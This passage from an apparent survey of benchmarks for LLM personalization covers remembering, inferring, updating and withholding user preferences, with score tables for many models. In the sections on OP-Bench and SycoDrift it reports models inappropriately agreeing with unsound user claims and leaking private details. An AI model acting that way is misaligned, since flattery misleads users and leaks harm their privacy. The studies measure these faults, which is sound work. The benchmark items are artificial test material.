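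With retrieval, the disagreement disappears, and all six models score highest on explicit preferences and lowest on the persona dialogues. This is probably because a choice dialogue opens with a request much like the final query, so a search for similar text finds it easily. The librarian's remark about gluten comes in a conversation about books, which doesn't look relevant to a question about restaurants. This supports the view that the persona form mainly tests whether a system can find the remark, while the choice form requires more interpretation.

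Guo and colleagues report that scores on RealPref fall from form 1 to form 4. They gave the models a bare query after a history of about 37,000 tokens and had a judge grade the free-text answers on three scales. They tested the differences for six models and counted a drop as significant only if it was significant on all three scales.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini show the clearest decline. Both score significantly lower on form 2 than on form 1, and lower again on forms 3 and 4, though the drop from form 3 to form 4 is not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score significantly higher on form 1 than on each of the other forms, which do not differ significantly from one another. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B show no significant decline.

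Four of the six models score lower on form 2 than on form 1, even though the user states the preference plainly in both. Only the two GPT-5 models drop significantly further on form 3, where the user hints at the preference instead. The evidence that surrounding conversation makes a preference harder to use is therefore stronger than the evidence that hinting does. No model drops significantly further on form 4, where the user spreads the evidence over several sessions. However, this form may also give the model more chances to notice the preference, because the user returns to the subject more than once.

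Guo and colleagues suggest that results for Llama and Qwen are flat across forms because these models rarely use preferences unprompted. The flat results therefore don't show that the models understand hints as well as statements. A smaller experiment with a longer history supports this explanation. When the researchers helped Qwen3-235B find the preference by giving it retrieved passages, its score for recognizing the preference fell from 4.45 out of 5 on form 1 to 3.89 on form 3 and 3.70 on form 4.

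The experiment also tested Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores information from earlier conversations. With Mem0, the scores were 4.48, 4.22 and 4.29, so most of the decline disappeared. A system that summarizes experiences as they accumulate may not need to reconstruct the preference when the query arrives.

PersonaMem-v2 doesn't pair its hidden cues with plain statements of the same preferences, so its scores don't measure how much accuracy drops when preferences are hidden. The scores are low, however, with GPT-5-Chat correctly answering 46% of the multiple-choice questions and 46% of the free-text questions. Across all the models tested, cutting the history to a quarter of its length did not significantly improve scores, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is interpreting the cues.

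Models had particular trouble distinguishing other people's preferences from the user's. Their accuracy was 17.5% on these items, compared with 42.1% on the user's own preferences. Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice version. The 17.5% figure varied a good deal between models, but it suggests that they often attribute other people's preferences to the user.

### Preferences carried into a new domain

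Each RealPref user has three preferences that they never express, which Guo and colleagues call generalized preferences. A language model deduces each one from several of the user's other preferences. For example, one user refuses classic fine dining, stays in quirky guesthouses and experiments with fantasy makeup, so the model deduces that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films.

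Guo and colleagues require the new preference to have the same underlying reason as the old ones and to belong to a closely related domain. Someone who wants bullet points in work emails may well want a structured meeting summary, but doesn't necessarily want blunt replies in casual chat. The film example only loosely meets the domain requirement, since restaurants, hotels and makeup are not obviously close to cinema, and many adventurous eaters also enjoy blockbusters.

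The judge nevertheless grades answers as if the inferred preference were a fact about the user. A low score can mean that the model failed to infer the preference, or that it inferred it and sensibly didn't rely on it. For a real user, a safer answer would include some independent films and keep the blockbusters.

Without a reminder, models scored lower on generalized preferences than on the original ones. With a reminder, the Qwen, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models scored higher on generalized preferences than they had on the original ones without it. For these models, failing to consider the user's preferences at all was apparently a bigger obstacle than applying them in a new domain. The GPT-5 models also improved with a reminder, but their scores on generalized preferences stayed below their scores on the original ones without it. They already used many of the original preferences without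 a reminder, so the new domain accounts for more of their difficulty.

### Details the assistant has to ask about

Sometimes a user's history doesn't contain enough information to infer a preference. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can recognize these cases. The agents operate a simulated iPhone for one synthetic user and can consult a log of 3,051 past events. They can also question the user, played by a language model that answers only what they ask.

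One of the 130 tasks is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The restaurant is inferable from past reservations, but tomorrow's party size and time are ask-only. Such details often concern the occasion rather than a lasting taste, but the agent must still decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

The researchers enforced this division when they built the tasks. Human reviewers checked that a dominant pattern or an explicit fact in the log supported each inferable detail. Where the evidence was weak or mixed, they changed the log until it supported a clear preference. They also checked that the ask-only details couldn't be inferred from the log. Where possible, they chose values that differed from the app's default settings, so an agent that accepts the defaults should usually fail.

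The table gives the percentage of each kind of detail that agents got right. It also shows the share of ask-only details they asked about (recall) and the share of their requests that obtained a new ask-only detail (precision).

| Agent | Inferable details | Ask-only details | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
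| Kimi K3 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Every agent does better on the inferable details than on the ask-only ones, by 25 to 46 percentage points, mainly because the agents rarely ask. In one failure, an agent booking a round trip left the app's pre-filled dates in place, never considering that the user might care about them. In other cases, agents realized that a detail was missing and guessed. Some guesses were evidently right, since Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% correct.

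Ning and colleagues then told two of the agents to look for missing information and ask about it before starting. Claude Sonnet 5's score on ask-only details rose from 41.5% to 82.0%, and the share of tasks it completed fully correctly rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its score on inferable details hardly changed, and its precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, meaning that more than half of its requests were unnecessary or repeated. Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar but smaller shift. With the instruction, both agents asked more questions but were no better at telling which ones were needed.

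More history didn't solve the problem either. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full log didn't raise it further. But with more history, the model asked about fewer of the ask-only details, which can't be learned from the log. It asked about 33.6% of them with less history and 21.2% with the full log.

PrefEval and RealPref can't reward a good question in this way, because each test ends with the model's next reply. PrefEval counts a reply that only asks for more information as unhelpful, and RealPref gives it 2 out of 5 for quality. Yet a user who once picked Horizon Zero Dawn might be glad if the assistant asked whether they chose it for the graphics or the open world.

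## Remembering a preference and using it unprompted

A model may violate a preference that the user stated clearly, either because it couldn't find the statement in a long history or because it could find it but didn't use it. Both failures can produce the same answer, but better memory would help only with the first. To tell them apart, researchers vary the amount of filler text and the position of the preference. They also add a reminder to the query or have a search program supply the relevant passage.

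### What a reminder reveals

PrefEval normally puts the preference in the first turn and the query in the last, with up to about 100,000 tokens of filler from LMSYS-Chat-1M between them. In the reminder condition, the query ends with a request to take the earlier discussion into account and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference".

Zhao and colleagues compared the two conditions on restaurant recommendations, using four leading models of 2024. The table gives the percentage of free-text answers that passed.

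| Model | 10 turns, zero-shot | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, zero-shot | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |

Let $z$ be the zero-shot score and $r$ the score with a reminder. If a reminder never makes a passing answer fail, then $r - z$ is the share of items on which the model can use the preference but does so only when reminded. For GPT-4o at ten turns, that share is 91%, so almost all its failures came from not using a preference it could find.

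At 300 turns without a reminder (zero-shot), GPT-4o scores 5% and o1-preview 14%. With a reminder, o1-preview rises to 98% but GPT-4o only to 23%. This means o1-preview could still find and apply nearly every preference but seldom did so unprompted, while GPT-4o mostly failed even with a reminder. GPT-4o's zero-shot score hardly changed between 10 and 300 turns, although the main cause of its failures probably did.

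These figures come from a single topic with about 56 questions, so Gemini's fall from 9% to 5% is a difference of two answers. Zhao and colleagues write that their budget kept them from testing GPT-4o at 300 turns, but their table lists two scores for it, which need confirmation. All four models are old, so the table is better evidence of how the method works than of how today's assistants behave.

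A model can fail an item with the reminder without having lost the preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 45% of the reminded items at ten turns, when the whole conversation was about 3,000 tokens long. A model may say that it has no record of the user's tastes, which PrefEval counts as unhelpful, or it may state the preference correctly and then give an answer that violates it. The remainder, $1 - r$, includes both these failures and cases where the model did lose the preference.

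The reminder also helps explain why accuracy drops so early. Without it, accuracy on explicit preferences fell from about 80% to below 30% as the filler grew to just five turns. With a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet still passed 99% of items at ten turns, so a little unrelated conversation apparently makes models stop treating the preference as relevant long before they lose the ability to find it.

The reminder turns the test into instruction following because it tells the model that a relevant preference exists and that the answer must respect it, which real users rarely bother to do. The reminded score therefore should not be reported as a measure of proactive use. Comparing scores with and without the reminder is still valid, since the reminder is needed only to show what the model could have done. A developer could also attach a standing reminder to every chat, but would then have to check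 its effect on requests unrelated to the user's preferences.

### Distance, length and position

Adding filler after a preference makes the input longer, moves the preference further from the query, and changes its relative position in the text. Any of these could lower the score.

Zhao and colleagues varied where the preference appeared in a 100-turn conversation, testing Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku on four topics. Both models adhered to the preference less often when it appeared around turn 50 than near the beginning or the end. Distance alone can't explain this, since a preference at turn 50 is closer to the query than one at turn 1. Researchers had already found the same weakness in factual retrieval, which they called "lost in the middle". PrefEval's main experiments put the preference at the start, so their scores may overstate how well models follow a preference stated halfway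 through a long conversation.

Guo and colleagues held the total length constant in a different way. They built two versions of each RealPref history, both 142,000 tokens long. In one, they scattered 140,000 tokens of filler among the sessions about the user. In the other, they scattered 35,000 tokens among those sessions and put the remaining 105,000 after them, just before the query. Models scored lower with the filler at the end, and the drop was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

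The test used preferences that users revealed over two or three sessions. A long stretch of filler before the query hurt performance more than filler scattered among those sessions, even though scattering separates the clues and should make them harder to combine. The comparison rules out total length as the cause, but it still partly confounds the clues' distance from the query with their position in the text, because moving the filler to the end also puts every clue in the first quarter.

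### Retrieval

If a model can't find a preference, a search program can fetch it. PrefEval's search program adds five earlier exchanges to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed when preferences were explicit, averaged over 20 topics. In the self-critique condition, the model answers, checks its answer against the user's earlier preferences, and rewrites it.

| Model and method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
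|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, reminder | 99 | 87 | 55 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, self-critique | 93 | 63 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, retrieval | 92 | 78 | 70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, zero-shot | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, reminder | 92 | 48 | 32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, self-critique | 91 | 40 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, retrieval | 85 | 63 | 51 |

At ten turns, a reminder works better than retrieval for both models, probably because the search sometimes misses the preference while the model can easily find it unaided. At 300 turns, retrieval works better. Self-critique becomes far less effective, as one would expect if the model can't find the preference to check its answer against.

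Retrieval in PrefEval, however, combines finding the preference with a reminder to use it, because the prompt that introduces the five exchanges also tells the model to "adhere to any preferences I've expressed". Adding a condition with the retrieved exchanges but no instruction would help separate the two effects. When Zhao and colleagues retrieved ten exchanges instead of five, the search found the preference more often, but adherence didn't improve. They suspect that the extra exchanges distracted the model.

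RealPref shows the same shift from reminders to retrieval in newer models, with longer histories. With 142,000 tokens of history, Guo and colleagues found that a reminder helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best with retrieval. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval was best for the GPT-5 models too. The length at which retrieval starts to help more than a reminder therefore roughly indicates when a model starts to lose track of what the user said.

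### Several preferences at once

Real users have many preferences. Zhao and colleagues stated one, spread others on different topics through the conversation, and then asked a question about the first. Adherence generally rose as they added preferences, both in Claude 3 models and in two Mistral models, although one might expect each new preference to make the others harder to remember. They conjecture that several such statements lead the model to attend more to everything the user has said about their tastes.

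Zhao and colleagues also tested conflicting preferences. For five topics, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an opposing preference, which they inserted into a 100-turn conversation before the preference being tested. Models followed the tested preference more often than when it appeared alone. In three of the four models, a conflicting preference helped more than an unrelated one, while Mistral 8x7B did slightly better with the unrelated one. The researchers suggest that two remarks on the same topic reinforce each other even when they disagree. For example, a user who asks for detailed paper summaries and later for concise ones has shown twice that they care about length.

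Other explanations fit these results too:

- The tested preference always came after the conflicting one, so a model that follows the latest remark on a topic would pass. This explains why the conflict did no harm, though not why it helped.
- The experiment with added preferences on Claude 3 Sonnet used the reminder, which refers to "my preference". When a history contains only one preference among a hundred turns of strangers' chat, the model may decide that there is none. Extra preferences make that mistake less likely, so the benefit might shrink or vanish without the reminder.
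- Because PrefEval tolerates unsuitable options that come with an explanation, a model that notices two opposing preferences could mention both, offer something for each, and pass without deciding which one is current.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that conflicting preferences can improve a model's ability to track changes in preference. To support this, they would need to reverse the order, stating the tested preference first and the opposing one second. If adherence to the now-outdated preference also rose, the model would be remembering the topic better without tracking the change.

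### Preferences that change without announcement

People often don't say when their preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer a change from events in the user's life. One of its users enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that keeps answering her with probing questions has remembered her earlier preference but failed to infer from her new job that it changed.

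The researchers' program records each synthetic user's preferences and the links between them, such as between diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, a language model writes the event together with new values for two to five linked preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new values, which later conversations may reveal. Because the program generates every conversation from the record, the researchers know which preference is current on any date. Each history covers six months and averages about 163,000 tokens.

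Each question offers five replies to the same message. In one example, a restaurant owner initially wants stories and imagery when she needs emotional support. After several events, including a fire at her restaurant, her recorded preference changes to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". One reply tells a story, which matched her preference in September. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. The others offer reflective questions, quick tips and sympathy. The distinctions can be fine, since a list of quick tips is similar to a short plan.

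Li and colleagues report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged preferences. They also count how many wrong answers match the old preference. If a model retains nothing about the preference, its errors should be spread evenly over the four wrong options, so about 25% of them should match the old preference. That share should be higher if the model retains the old preference but hasn't updated it.

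The absolute scores should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers kept only the questions that five models all got wrong in a blind test, about 9% of the candidates. This removed questions with guessable answers, but it can also push scores below the 20% expected from guessing. Ten of the 25 models tested scored below 20%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was small (25.1% against 27.9%), so most errors must have some other cause. The old preference accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers on average. Three language models wrote the histories and questions, and the excess over 25% came almost entirely from o3's questions, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The averages are therefore weak evidence that models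 keep using outdated preferences.

A smaller experiment, with 200 questions and newer models, gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues cut each history down to the conversations about the old preference, the life event, and any later signs of the new preference. In another condition, they added one sentence in which the user states the change. They also told each model to take notes on the relevant conversations, recording any changes, and then answer from the notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

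| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Stating the change in preference helped, but shortening the history to a median of 5,300 tokens didn't help either model, so length wasn't the obstacle. With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 76 of its 146 errors, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 47 of 84. In these cases, the models evidently remembered the old preference but failed to revise it.

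GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the change. Some of these errors may come from unclear answer options. When the researchers showed the two models one reply at a time and asked which of the five values it expressed, both named the intended value only about 82% of the time.

Retrieval did well in PrefEval but lowers scores in HorizonBench. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 43% with only ten selected turns, across four selection methods. Mem0, a memory system that extracts information as conversations arrive, left GPT-4.1 near 20%, about the same as with the full history. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion, for example, has little in common with a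 question about whether it is better to be respected or liked. A search can fetch the preference in PrefEval because some passage states or shows it, but in HorizonBench the model often has to infer the new preference from a conversation that describes the event and never mentions the preference.

Repetition didn't reliably help either. The new preference came up more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories. In the histories written by o3, models did worse on these questions than on ones where the old preference came up more often (20.8% versus 34.4%), and the same was true in those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (21.5% versus 29.2%). The histories written by Gemini 3 Flash showed a small difference in the other direction. These results are some evidence against the idea that repeated mentions are enough to strengthen adherence.

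Whether a model should revise a preference after a life event depends on how clearly the event indicates a change. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of the questions, so most of these events do indicate the intended change.

Events in real life are usually less telling. To set the 15% figure, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience and again two weeks later, participants rated six preferences that it might affect, on a seven-point scale. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. In those cases an average of 2.6 ratings moved, so the chance that any particular preference shifted in this way was about

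$$0.175 \times \frac{2.6}{6} \approx 0.08$$

The figure depends on the threshold, since 45.7% of events qualify if a two-point move is enough. It is also weak evidence about promotions or serious illness, because participants reported on new experiences they had planned for the next two weeks. Still, it suggests that after an ordinary event, an assistant that relies on what the user last said will usually be right.

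## When a preference should be set aside

An assistant can correctly remember a user's current preference and still be wrong to apply it. Someone who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish remembering a preference from judging whether it applies. Whether it applies depends on the request and the circumstances, such as who will read the answer, who else it affects and what the user needs from it.

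Few people would dispute that a preference should be set aside in some cases. In one test, a model writing to a bank loan officer for a user who likes humour opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Reasonable people disagree about other cases. A distinctive layout might make a formal letter easier to read or might look out of place, and the people who labelled the benchmark's items didn't always agree on which.

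### Why applying items need counterparts

In PrefEval, the preference applies to every query. Suppose a researcher pairs each of 100 such items with a second item that has the same preference but a situation where it doesn't apply. A model passes a pair only if it uses the preference in the first item and leaves it out of the second. The table assumes that every answer is otherwise good.

| Model's behaviour | Applying items passed | Non-applying items passed | Pairs passed |
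|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the preference | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never uses it | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | about 50 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Right on 80 of each kind | 80 | 80 | 60 to 80 |

A benchmark with only applying items gives the first model a perfect score. Averaging over all 200 items gives the first three models about 50% each, which hides how differently they behave. Let $a$ be the rate at which a model uses the preference when it applies and $b$ the rate when it doesn't. The share of pairs passed, $s$, then satisfies

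$$a - b \le s \le \min(a,\ 1 - b)$$

The difference $a - b$, called selectivity, is zero for any model that ignores the circumstances. The two rates alone don't determine $s$, because a model's errors may fall on the same pairs or on different ones.

### Requests that call for nothing personal

One way to test restraint is to collect requests for which stored information about the user is useless or misleading. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 users whose histories come from an existing collection of long conversations. Its 1,700 items cover three forms of over-personalization.

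| Fault | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 418 | A user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS |
| Repetition | 882 | A user interested in working from home asks several different questions and gets much the same answer |
| Sycophancy (undue agreement) | 400 | A user asks whether the assistant remembers a year abroad that the user never mentioned |

The irrelevance items include 100 designed to mislead the model into using a personal detail that doesn't apply. In one, a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and a model may suggest coding because of the engineer's job.

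To measure repetition, a program turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computes the average similarity $\bar{s}$ between answers. The score is $1 - \bar{s}$, so varied answers score higher. This score works better for preferences about hobbies than for restrictions. A user who can't eat gluten should get restaurant advice that always accounts for it, and the score can't be used to tell that consistency from the repetition of a model stuck on one topic.

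Two annotators compared an answer written with access to the user's memories with one written without, not knowing which was which. They kept an item if they judged the answer with memories inappropriate, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. On the resulting items, memory systems lowered average scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system. Because the annotators selected items on which memory did harm, these drops don't show how often it does harm in ordinary use.

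OP-Bench also has the opposite flaw to PrefEval's, because a model that knows nothing about the user gets the best score. Hu and colleagues therefore tested memory separately. Methods that filtered or condensed the retrieved memories raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but those with the largest gains often lowered memory scores, by up to 8.5%. The memory test measures recall of facts, so the loss in preference following could be larger or smaller.

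### Counting both kinds of error

BenchPreS tests whether a model applies the stored preferences that suit a letter and leaves out the others in the same letter. Each of its 10 synthetic users has about 152 stored attributes, including five preferences about how to write: a role to adopt, a style, a tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. The model writes to 39 recipients for set purposes, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company. Three annotators labelled each preference as suitable or unsuitable for each letter, and on average 1.7 of the five were suitable. A judge model then checked which preferences appeared in each letter, and it agreed with a human annotator on 89% of 300 cases.

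The table shows how often, in percent, four models used suitable and unsuitable preferences. For the last two columns, the prompt also told the models to include only preferences appropriate to the task and suppress the rest.

| Model | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable, with instruction | Unsuitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 | 86 | 85 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88 | 61 | 85 | 41 |
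| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 53 | 85 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 41 | 87 | 22 |

All ten models tested could list every preference when asked, so memory was not the problem. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more suitable preferences also apply more unsuitable ones, as if a single tendency to personalize controlled both. The results for these four models don't support this well, because their rates for suitable preferences are within two points of one another, while their rates for unsuitable ones range from 41% to 86%. The instruction also cut Gemini's errors by 74 points while lowering its rate for suitable preferences by only four.

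The standard prompt tells the model that the stored memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The high error rates may partly reflect how literally each model follows that sentence. A developer who controls the prompt can easily fix much of the problem with an instruction, although DeepSeek still used 41% of the unsuitable preferences after receiving one.

Reasoning before answering didn't help by itself. In both model families compared, it increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. But when the prompt included the instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version on both kinds of preference.

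### Giving a preference partial weight

Some preferences should have only a little influence on a response. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) use three labels in their benchmark, RPEval, for how much a preference should count. *Ignore* means a general answer, *support* means general suggestions plus some that fit the preference, and *dominate* means only suggestions that fit it. If a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for music to fall asleep to, the right label is *ignore*.

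GPT-4.1 expanded 20 hand-written scenarios into 100. The researchers generated everyday queries from these, labeled each query, and generated a preference to match, which produced 8,255 items. Annotators checked more than 1,000 of them and initially agreed on 91.86%. The final test set has 953 items.

People who labelled the items blind got 86% of the ignore items right. Four models got between 6% and 38% right, even though the models were instructed to judge whether each preference was relevant. GPT-5 got 12% of the ignore items right, 58% of the support items and 82% of the dominate items. When an item listed several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

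Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did score below GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, and results from only four models are weak evidence for a trend.

The labels also distinguish kinds of error in free-text answers. If an answer is built entirely around a preference that should only have supported it, the researchers call it a filter bubble. If it adds suggestions based on a preference it should have ignored, it contains redundant information. Both errors were common, while failing to use a relevant preference was rare.

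### One request, two situations

In BenchPreS and RPEval, cases where a preference applies can differ from cases where it doesn't in other ways too. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) controls for this by changing only the situation and keeping the preference and the wording of the request the same. In one example, a user who thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly hot asks, "What should I order?" The user is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

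The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, built around 45 preferences. GPT-5.5 wrote them and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them. The researchers then gave a third model only the request and the four candidate replies, and dropped any pair for which it picked the preference-based reply more than once in three tries.

In the selection task, the model chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, two depart from it (only one of which says so), and one is off-topic. In the generation task, a pair passes only if the model uses the preference in the first situation, doesn't use it in the second, and gives an answer that suits each situation. All figures are percentages.

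| Model | Selection: used when it applies | Selection: used when it doesn't | Selection: pairs passed | Generation: used in both | Generation: pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
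| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

In free text, every model usually used the preference in both situations. A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's share of passed pairs only from 17.9% to 26.8%. This improvement was smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's in BenchPreS, perhaps because a letter to a loan officer is obviously formal, while a companion's hiccups only hint that the preference should be set aside.

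The selection scores partly reflect common sense about the situation rather than knowledge of the user. When Lu and colleagues removed all the stored memories, including the preference, the five models they tested kept more than half their selectivity. Gemini 3.5 Flash's selectivity, for example, fell from 56.0 points to 37.3. A model doesn't need to know that the user loves chilli to see that a mild soup suits the hiccuping companion.

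The generation scores leave out pairs in which either answer hedged between two options, such as suggesting one dish if the user is eating alone and another if they have company. This exclusion can't account for the low scores, because Gemini 3.5 Flash would have reached only about 29% even if every excluded pair had passed.

Some of the answers marked as failures may not be failures. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter, with just enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop. The judge failed this answer for not working within the user's budget, but a user who really drinks nothing else might have welcomed it.

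Two people who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed on applicability 99.25% of the time. But they saw revised versions of the situations, so their agreement doesn't directly validate the pairs used to test the models. The free-text grades came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also approved the pairs.

### What personalization can cost

If models that use preferences better are worse at holding back, better memory should make over-personalization worse. PersonaMem-v3 lets researchers check this because it scores both abilities. Jiang and colleagues gave two models either the user's full history or notes the model had written while reading it. The restraint score averages results on three tasks: answering a general question, answering without exposing a painful private event, and responding where personal details would be unwelcome. For example, a hotel recommendation that mentioned the user's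 interest in facial surgery would fail.

| Model and what it received | Personalized answers | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 46.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5, its own notes | 57.7 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 45.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, its own notes | 52.5 | 69.9 |

GPT-5.5 gained 11 points on personalized answers but lost four on restraint, a trade-off Jiang and colleagues call an over-personalization tax. Gemini improved on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. On the private-event task, Gemini leaked private information in 36.6% of its answers with the full history, but in only 6.5% with notes.

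The researchers also swapped the notes. Both models showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's notes than with Gemini's, though the paper reports differences of 8.4 and 9.7 points in its text and 4.7 and 1.5 in its results table. The quality of the notes seems to matter, but it can't explain why GPT-5.5 did worse with its own notes than with the full history. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in its notes as safe to reuse, while Gemini treats them as background. In support of this, adding 40 posts about sensitive events to the notes lowered Gemini's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.5, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference.

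A stored profile can also make a model more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Its test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages written to draw such agreement, each labelled in advance for whether the user's claim is sound. The paper's automated grader matched human labels on about 92% of 299 answers.

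Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the result. The increase shrank to 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive models are to a user's profile, not how often they flatter real users.

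A preference about the form of an answer can also damage its content. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) added relevant preferences, such as a liking for concise answers, to factual multiple-choice questions. They measured the breakage rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and 26% for the much smaller Mistral-7B. A request for brevity can cut short the reasoning that a hard question needs. Because the breakage rate leaves out wrong answers that the preference corrects, it can overstate the net fall in accuracy.

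PrefEval would miss this kind of damage because it doesn't check accuracy. Okite and colleagues reduced it by having one model answer without seeing the preference and another adapt the answer to the user. With this method, Llama 3 70B got the facts wrong or failed to follow the preference on 6.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, down from 9.0%.

### Who decides what is appropriate

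Every score for restraint depends on someone's judgment that a preference didn't belong. For BenchPreS, three of the paper's authors judged the candidate preferences and kept only the 94.3% on which they agreed unanimously. The researchers had already cut the 49 candidate pairs of recipient and task to 39, dropping those where the answer might depend on personal relationships or culture. One dropped pair involved negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where a joke might help or might start a fight.

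GPT-5.2 used 41% of the preferences that three people all considered unsuitable. Their agreement makes these errors hard to excuse, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence of good judgment in a message to an ex-partner, where users may need that judgment more than in a letter to the tax office.

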